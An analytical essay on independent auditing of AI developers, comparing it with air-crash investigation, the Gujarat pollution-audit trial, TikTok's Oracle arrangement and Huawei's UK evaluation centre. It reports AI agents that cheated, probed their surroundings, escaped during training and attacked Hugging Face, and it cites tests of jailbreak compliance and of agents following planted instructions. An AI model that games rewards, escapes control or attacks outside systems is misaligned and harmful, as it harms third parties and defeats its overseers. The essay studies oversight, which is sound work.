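Transcripts can show the reasons agents wrote down, but not why training produced a model that would act on them. OpenAI attributes this to training that sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing the systems around it. The company's own analysis found that such probing increased during one training run. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders would need the training data to check it.

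With access to the research model, they could also have run experiments. For example, they could have given it the same problems with an option to declare a problem impossible, and checked whether it still tried to escape. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and that these accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed. If the option had stopped most escapes, that would have been good evidence that impossible problems were an important cause.

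### The comparison with air accidents

Some critics want investigators of AI incidents to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. As a federal agency, it does not need an airline's permission to investigate. Its investigators can take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders and subpoena documents and witnesses. The Board decides what to examine and publishes its own finding on the probable cause.

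The NTSB relies on companies for expertise, and an aircraft manufacturer's engineers often help establish the facts, so the help from OpenAI's staff is not a flaw in itself. But the NTSB keeps the companies out of its final analysis. They may propose findings, which the Board can ignore. The NTSB also doesn't have to worry, as METR did, that it will lose access to the next accident if its report is harsh.

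Air crash investigators also start with better records. Regulations require airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash, but nobody appears to have set a comparable standard for AI agents' logs.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, and its major investigations commonly take a year or more, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model. METR and Redwood published within seven weeks of the attack. A similar agency for AI could partly avoid such a delay by releasing the basic facts early, as the NTSB does in its preliminary reports. It would need people who understand how models are trained, and would probably still have to use AI to read the transcripts.

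### What remained in dispute

The investigation largely settled which models took part, how they worked together and whether anyone had told them to attack Hugging Face. It also gave a well-supported account of their motive. An objector could still doubt the exact figures, but would need reason to think OpenAI or GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the investigators on a large scale.

The investigation did not settle whether the products OpenAI sells are safe from similar behaviour, so customers still have to rely mainly on the developer's word. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the safeguards and instructions in its coding product reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

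The investigation did not end the dispute over OpenAI's conduct. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He wants a court to order better safeguards and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices he considers risky.

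OpenAI responded by pointing to its work since the incident, including the publication of independent reports. The METR and Redwood report is good evidence that the company let outsiders see a great deal. But it does little to rebut the main allegation, and does not show that Bonta is right, because the agreement excluded the safeguards. The warning signs in OpenAI's own report probably support his case more than anything the outsiders found.

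The complaint also casts doubt on how much a single investigation could reveal. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the figures are right, the public did not know about most of the incidents, and METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate whether the July attack was part of a pattern.

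One of the alleged incidents took place on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced security improvements. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but still had no automatic way to stop the run.

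## Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI invited the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own embedded evaluators. Reuters reports that experts think this threatens the evaluators' independence. In most other industries, the audited company also pays the auditor and can hire a different one next time.

### How lenient auditors win business

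Suppose one audit firm fails 5% of the companies it examines and a more thorough one fails 20%. A company that doubts it would pass will hire the first firm, which may also be cheaper because it does less testing. The thorough firm loses clients until it relaxes its standards or closes, even if nobody offers a bribe.

Choosing its own auditor helps a company even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a product has a flaw and each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company can hire them one after another and keep the bad reports private, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report. The public sees only that report and may think the chance of missing the flaw was 20%.

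Arthur Andersen audited the US energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, the damage to Andersen's reputation drove away its other clients, but by then thousands of people had lost jobs and pensions.

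Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate packages of loans. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an employee at one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the firm.

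Researchers have found signs of the same pressure in ratings of companies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

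### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this pressure comes from a randomized trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an outside firm for a yearly audit. The rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

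These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 stayed under the old rules and 233 came under new ones for two years, starting in 2009. The new rules made four changes:

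- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

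Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants still under the old rules. The auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with about 5% under the new rules. For fine particles, an air pollutant, auditors under the old rules reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the back-check readings were over the limit.

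Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Recruiting more honest firms therefore does not fully explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference, and capping such readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

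Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. But the bonuses began at all of these plants at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

### How far the result carries over to AI

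Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI auditors would probably also report more truthfully if they didn't lose business by doing so, but the Gujarat system would be hard to copy.

Gujarat had numerical pollution limits and a standard way to measure each pollutant, so a second team could check the first team's results. AI evaluators have no comparable agreed standards. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. If two evaluators produced those figures separately, a regulator could not tell from the gap whether either had been lenient.

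Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do the same work. There are far fewer AI evaluators, and they specialise. A lottery among all of them might assign SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, to investigate whether a model deceives its developer.

Plant owners also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. A bad report on an AI company may have no such consequence, in which case even honest auditors might not change the company's behaviour much.

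### Who funds the evaluators

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its funders include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This rule seems to have been looser once. An undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, described METR as open to such donations as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers or make up half its funding.

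But METR does accept free use of the companies' models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that free computing and work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An accountant who loses one client can usually find another, but if the few leading developers stopped cooperating with METR, charitable funding could not buy it access to their unreleased models.

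METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This second objection is harder to answer. METR showed that it will publish unwelcome findings when it criticised OpenAI's monitoring, but it can't stop a developer from ending the arrangement.

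Apollo Research depends on OpenAI too, at least for its current assessment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI is providing the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests as well as access to the models.

Commercial evaluators may have other interests in the developer's success. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture could well meet that standard, because a large consulting firm can survive without one client. But it has a business interest in promoting Anthropic's tools, which a damaging safety report could make harder to sell.

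An evaluator may also hope that the developer will buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but another small firm might be tempted to avoid offending a possible buyer.

The evaluators are tiny compared with the developers. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. AI companies also pay so well that METR has found it hard to recruit researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio, for example, had only four days with Astra. It could have refused to test the model, but then there would have been one fewer outside check before release.

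### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Two of the three researchers link their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work, and said she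 had asked the company to remove it.

OpenAI, however, said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

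The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

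Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right. A company can have good reasons both to dismiss someone and to keep the details private. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong reasons not to admit it, so the remaining employees can't safely assume that OpenAI's explanation is true.

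This matters to an audit even if OpenAI acted fairly. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor failed but thinks there is a 5% chance that telling an evaluator will end their career. Many people in that position would keep quiet. The evaluator might then truthfully report that nobody had mentioned a problem, and the public might wrongly find this reassuring. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties.

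In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers clear and good rules a key early test of whether OpenAI means this. Apollo's agreement in November provides some clear rules, but it lets OpenAI choose which employees Apollo speaks to, so an engineer can follow such rules safely and still be unable to tell the evaluator what went wrong.

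### Licensed private verifiers

Some people want governments to license private auditors of AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supports one such system. As Scholl describes it, the government sets standards for the outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations. Developers who volunteer must be certified by one of these organisations, and in return they receive partial protection from legal liability. A verifier that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence.

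Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and someone else would measure it. That separation would have been useful in the dispute over Fable 5, in which the Commerce Department both imposed the controls and tested the model through its own institute, CAISI.

Scholl replies that facts are hard to keep out of politics. Vaccines, for example, are safe but still politically contentious. His main objection is that verifiers would compete for developers' business by being quick and cheap, and would check only the minimum that the government required. The rating agencies were also government-certified. Customers might not demand stricter checks either, because some of the harm from an unsafe AI system may fall on other people.

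Gujarat's old system closely resembled the one Freedman supports. The state set the limits and certified the auditors, plants chose among the certified auditors, and dishonest auditors could lose their certification. The high rate of false readings strongly supports Scholl's objection. Freedman's version might do worse in one respect, because developers could opt out of audits. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no report in a given year.

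But the experiment also counts against Scholl's broader claim that auditors competing in a market will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. The same private firms reported much more truthfully once the plants could no longer choose or pay them. A government could therefore license private verifiers, as Freedman wants, but assign them itself and check their work.

Scholl's answer is that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to encourage verifiers to invent better tests. The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat suggest a partial solution, since auditors can compete to be right instead of to please clients. However, those auditors were using established methods, so the experiment did not test whether bonuses would encourage anyone to develop new methods, which AI auditing badly needs.

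The Gujarat result gives only limited support to Freedman's separation of facts from politics. Officials could set a pollution limit and leave the measurement to an engineer because both sides knew what the measurement meant. If officials told a verifier only to keep the risk of cyberattacks "low", the verifier would have to make the political choice of what counted as low.

### Ways to make auditors less dependent

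Random assignment is the most direct way to keep developers from choosing their own auditors. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of claim and draw one at random from the relevant list. The developer could object only for a stated reason, such as the evaluator owning shares in a rival. This could work even with two evaluators on a list, because neither would get more work by being lenient. But with so few, the public body would struggle to drop one that did poor work. The developer would also have to share its secrets with people it had not chosen, and would probably resist doing so unless the law required it.

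Pooled funding separates the assessor's income from the company it examines. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. At the spending levels they used in 2025, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. They want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

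If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked an assessor's findings could put pressure on the whole fund by threatening to leave. A compulsory levy would avoid this. The Gujarat trial used money raised for the study, so it did not test a fund that depended on the companies being audited. METR already takes no fees from developers, so pooled money would help it recruit but would not secure access.

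An evaluator who wants to work at OpenAI next year has a reason not to embarrass it now. A cooling-off period could address this by barring evaluators from joining a company for, say, two years after assessing it. A similar rule could keep former employees from assessing a company while they still hold its shares, which they often can't sell immediately, according to Koivula and Tlaie. The drawback would be considerable in a field with so few experts, because some might never become evaluators if it meant giving up a better-paid job later.

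Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating the assessors who work with a single company. The old Gujarat rules required rotation, but false reports were still common. If the company chooses the next auditor, the current one still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

A supervisor of auditors could decide who is qualified, investigate complaints and punish bad work. The United States created such a body for the auditors of public companies in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Companies still chose their own auditors, however, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

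Back-checks like those in Gujarat would require a supervisor to repeat some of the AI evaluators' tests, with the same access to the developer's systems. The supervisor could also plant known flaws, as researchers do in auditing games. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the supervisor could arrange with a developer to hide a flaw in a test copy of a model, or to remove a few hours from a set of logs, without telling the evaluator. After enough of these trials, the supervisor could estimate how often each evaluator misses a flaw and pay or assign work accordingly. Because the developer would have to help plant the flaws, the supervisor would also need to make sure that nobody there warned the evaluator.

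## When the objector does not accept the result

Knowing how likely an evaluator is to miss a flaw helps a doubter judge how much a favourable report should change their mind. The doubter also has to judge whether the evaluator would have reported a flaw it found.

### What a clean report is worth to a doubter

Let *p* be the probability that the doubter gives to a serious flaw before the audit, and let *m* be the miss probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a sound system always passes. The probability that a system is flawed and passes is *p* × *m*, and the probability that it is sound and passes is 1 − *p*. After a pass, the doubter should therefore put the probability of a flaw at

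*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

The formula assumes that the auditor is honest. Suppose the doubter thinks there is a probability *c* that the auditor would pass any system, perhaps because the developer chose the auditor and could end its access. A flawed system then passes with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*, where the second term is the probability that the auditor is honest but misses the flaw. The doubter should use this sum in place of *m* in the formula.

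The table applies this to two imaginary readers of the same favourable report, from an audit with a miss probability of 20%.

| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flaw before the audit (*p*) | 30% | 70% |
| Probability that the auditor would pass anything (*c*) | 0% | 50% |
| Probability that a flawed system passes | 20% | 60% |
| Probability of a flaw after a pass | 8% | 58% |

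These numbers are only an illustration, and a real doubter would have to guess at *c*. Neither reader has reasoned badly, yet the report has widened the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 50.

Better tests would do little to reassure the suspicious reader. Even if an honest auditor never missed a flaw, that reader's estimate would still be 54% after a pass. If the reader fully trusted the auditor, a pass on the original imperfect test would lower it to 32%. A second pass from the same auditor would lower the suspicious reader's estimate only from 58% to about 55%, even if the auditor's misses were independent, because an auditor who passes everything would pass the system again. A second pass from someone the reader fully trusts would lower it to 22%.

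An unfavourable report would convince both readers that the system is unsound, because in this model a sound system never fails an audit, and an auditor who passes everything would not have issued such a report.

The formula covers only flaws that exist at the time of the audit. If an objector thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will order the company to misuse an otherwise safe AI system next year, even a perfect audit does not change that estimate. The US government had a similar worry about TikTok, that China could order its parent company to misuse the app.

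### TikTok and Oracle

The video app TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States. Its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, where the law requires it to help with the government's intelligence work. US officials feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' personal data or secretly influence which videos they saw.

In August 2022, after long negotiations, TikTok made its final offer of a security agreement that would have let ByteDance keep the app. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out the terms. A US subsidiary, whose key managers would need the government's approval, would handle the security of the American service. The software company Oracle would store users' data in the United States and inspect the source code, including the recommendation system that selects each user's videos. The government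 could order TikTok to shut down the American platform in some circumstances.

ByteDance's engineers would still write much of the code, but Oracle would have to review their updates before they reached American users. A separate source code inspector would check the review process. The plan also included an outside monitor, an auditor and a cybersecurity auditor.

The U.S. government told TikTok in March 2023 that the proposed agreement was not enough. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained why in a sworn declaration (2024). ByteDance had said that the platform contained 2 billion lines of code, compared with about 50 million in Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take it three years even if the code never changed, and ByteDance changed it regularly. Newman wrote that monitoring the agreement would take far more resources than the government and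 Oracle had.

He also argued that reading every line of code would not be enough. TikTok's staff can promote a video by hand, which the company calls "heating", and the code is the same whether they promote a concert or propaganda. Similarly, outside monitors could see that data had gone to ByteDance, but not whether someone there wanted it for engineering or for Chinese intelligence.

The government would therefore have had to trust ByteDance to keep its word, but it did not trust the company. One of the reasons Newman gave was a Forbes report that ByteDance had fired four of its internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists.

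Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department official who testified for TikTok, answered the US government's objections. He said the 2 billion lines of code covered the whole platform, whereas the iPhone app had 18.6 million. The agreement committed Oracle to finishing its first review within 180 days. By his account, reviewers would scan the code automatically, compare any borrowed open-source code with the public originals, and read only selected parts by hand. After the first review, they could concentrate on changes to the code. He said "heating", the practice of promoting chosen videos, would also leave a record to audit, because every promotion campaign had an identification number that the US subsidiary would have to approve.

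Simkins is more convincing about the size of the code. Even at Oracle's slower estimate, reviewers would have to read nearly 2 million lines a day, so Oracle presumably never meant to review them all by hand. However, automated scans are best at finding known kinds of flaw and may miss one that a skilled engineer has disguised. The records of heating would also help, since an auditor could count how many promoted videos criticised the United States. But the subsidiary's staff would approve the campaigns, and the government predicted that those staff would not resist pressure from China.

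The government thought that even an honest and well-equipped inspector would probably miss this kind of misuse. In the formula, that means *m* is close to 1, and a favourable report barely changes the doubter's view. The government did not accuse Oracle of being willing to approve anything.

### How the courts treated the refusal

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of it. TikTok challenged the law and presented its proposed agreement as a less drastic alternative.

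The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the law on 6 December 2024. TikTok had argued that the court should look into disputed facts, such as whether Oracle could review the code. The court answered that whether Oracle's review would be sufficient was "a matter of judgment, not of fact". Even if TikTok was right on every disputed fact, ruling for it would have required the judges to override the government's assessment of the risk, which they thought would be wholly inappropriate. They accepted this assessment although the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The government did say that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at China's demand.

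In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The justices relied on the risk to Americans' data and did not decide whether fear of manipulated content would have been enough to justify the law. They held that the government had latitude to choose its solution, whether or not they thought it was the best one. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately that the size and complexity of TikTok's software might make violations impossible to detect. He called his observations tentative because the court had had only a fortnight to resolve the case.

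Both courts decided that Congress and the president had the right to judge the risk and could reject Oracle's inspection. Neither court found that the inspection would have failed, so they left the technical argument between Newman and Simkins unresolved.

### What Oracle checks now

On 22 January 2026 a group of investors took control of TikTok's American business through a joint venture. MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026) lists Oracle among the investors who together own 80.1% of the venture. Oracle owns 15%.

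The venture is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. According to the announcement published by the investment firm Silver Lake, another of the owners, the venture itself will continually review the source code, "assisted by" Oracle. IANS's *TikTok forms US joint venture under security order* reports that outside experts will also review and certify the venture's cybersecurity programme. Their certificate could show that the venture guards its data well, but probably not why someone promoted a particular video.

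Few people outside the venture know what help Oracle provides. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Oracle that it had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. His office also revived the objection that the code has an estimated 2 billion lines. Bloomberg Law notes in *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* that Oracle and TikTok had already spent several years and billions of dollars on a similar partnership.

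Oracle is a weaker third party than it would have been under the 2022 proposal, because it now owns part of the business whose code it checks. Yet the government accepted an arrangement that looks a lot like the one ByteDance had proposed years earlier (Fortune, 2026). ByteDance's stake in the business has fallen below 20%, and a different president was in office when the government agreed. As with Fable 5, the objector seems to have settled for a new arrangement rather than been persuaded by a test.

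### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

TikTok has said that Oracle compiles the app and delivers it to the app stores. If so, users get an app built from the code that Oracle inspected. British inspectors of Huawei's equipment spent years trying to establish that the software in use was built from the code they had inspected.

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment to Britain's phone and internet networks. In 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers examined its products and source code for weaknesses. The centre belonged to a company that Huawei indirectly owned, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). By ISO's definition, this looks more like a first-party check than a third-party one.

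The government compensated for this with more supervision. In 2014 it created the Oversight Board, led by a senior British security official, to judge the centre's work and report each year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, reviewed the engineers' competence. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that, in the 2020 report, the firm found no major concern.

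The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". But in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

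One reason was that the centre could not routinely show that the software in British networks matched the source code it had inspected. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The binary can depend on the compiler's version, its settings and even the time of day. Identical source code can therefore produce different binaries, and an inspector who finds a difference can't easily tell whether it is harmless or whether someone has added something. Capacity Media quotes the NCSC's remedy, "repeatable builds" for every product in Britain, which would let the centre compile the source code itself and compare the result with the software in the network. Commsrisk reports that the NCSC wanted this comparison for every version in use.

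The comparison is an older form of the identity checks that AI auditors need. The board's other concern in 2018 was software from outside suppliers, because Huawei didn't control it well enough and some of it would lose long-term support in 2020.

The board gave limited assurance again in 2019, but Li and Soo reported that it did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. In 2020, according to Converge Digest, the board described a security flaw of "national significance" and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned improvements.

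These reports are good evidence that an evaluator can embarrass the company that owns it, at least when a government supervises the work. But they did not settle whether Huawei was safe, because both sides could use them. Huawei's defenders could point out that after years of inspection, the board blamed poor engineering rather than espionage. Its critics could reply that careless code makes it easy to pass off a deliberate weakness as a mistake. The board's conclusion fit both views because it addressed how well anyone could manage the risk, not what Huawei intended.

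### Why Britain banned Huawei anyway

In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, the British government decided that Huawei could still supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. It evidently thought operators could tolerate the known defects if they kept Huawei out of the most important systems.

The ban came that July for a different reason. In May the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC expected Huawei to replace those chips and redesign its products, and thought it would be much harder to be confident in the new versions. Ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

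The evaluation centre could not have prevented this by writing a better report, because the new worry was about equipment that Huawei had not built yet. The United States and some members of the governing party had also been pressing the British government to exclude Huawei. Ministers gave the technical argument as their reason, but outsiders can't be sure how much it influenced them.

### American tests of Chinese models

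In the disputes over TikTok and Huawei, a government had to decide whether to believe someone else's inspection, but the US government ran its own tests on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's AI models and asked others to believe the results.

On 30 September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The main findings on safety and reliability, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, were these:

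- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.
- Agents that ran on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted to divert them from the user's task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

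CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and that one American model did similar work for 35% less on average.

The jailbreak result is the most useful in a dispute about safety, because the gap is so large that modest errors in choosing or grading the requests could hardly explain it. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret because the announcement gives a ratio without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 72% instead of 6%. The finding about narratives depends on someone deciding which statements are misleading, and a Chinese reader is unlikely to accept the US Commerce Department's judgment on that.

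CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and called V4 the most capable Chinese model to date in the fields the evaluation covered. The table shows some of the scores NIST published.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, CAISI's own) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
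| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public programming test and 16 points behind on CAISI's private one. V4 Pro may have seen the public problems in training, or the two tests may measure different skills. A DeepSeek supporter could also suspect that CAISI had designed a test that suited American models, and couldn't check without seeing the questions. Keeping the questions private prevents models from training on them, but it also requires everyone else to trust CAISI.

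All nine benchmarks measure capability. They do not show whether V4 Pro resists jailbreaks any better than its predecessors did.

### Whether a rival government can be a third party

As in the dispute over Fable 5, CAISI was not a third party in the 2025 evaluation. Its instructions included assessing the state of international competition in AI. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the word "adversary". CAISI had an obvious interest in a result that the head of its department celebrated, however careful its staff were.

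The suspicion here is the reverse of the one about auditors whom developers choose, because a rival may be too ready to find fault. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that a system is flawed, the miss probability is 20%, and the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the tester would fail anything. A flawed system then fails with probability 90% and a sound one with probability 50%. After a bad report, the reader should raise the 30% only to about 44%. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones.)

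By the same reasoning, praise from a rival deserves extra weight. CAISI reported that V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on both mathematics tests in the table, and it had little reason to exaggerate that result. Publishing such scores is also some evidence that CAISI would not fail a model just because it is Chinese.

DeepSeek published the weights of the models that CAISI tested, so a laboratory in a third country could repeat the jailbreak test without anyone's permission. The parties to the Fable 5 dispute did not have this option. The laboratory would need either CAISI's requests and grading rules or its own. If it also found that the models complied with around 90% of malicious requests, it would hardly matter that a rival government had reported the result first.

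A government is unlikely to see the weights of a closed model from a rival country, so the two governments could instead agree on a test and let evaluators from a country that both accept carry it out. They would still need to find such a country, and its evaluators would need the skill to test the most capable models.

### What the public says about audits

Governments have officials who can read a technical report, but most of the public will see at most a headline or a label. Researchers have mainly studied whether labels and assurances make people more willing to trust AI.

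For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, working with KPMG, surveyed 17,193 people in 17 countries. Three quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurance mechanisms were in place, such as accuracy monitoring, independent ethics review and certification. This shows approval in principle, since the respondents were predicting their reactions to a system that nobody had described in detail and had no audit report to read.

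Interviews suggest that people's support for audits depends on who does the checking. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) asked interviewees about labels for AI systems. Most comments on trust in the labels were positive, and many interviewees liked the idea of a central, independent body issuing them. One thought that users themselves should decide who certifies AI, "quite democratically". But interviewees distinguished trust in a label from trust in AI. The researchers also counted 20 sceptical remarks about AI in general and 8 about regulation. Someone with such doubts may believe a label and still not want to use the product.

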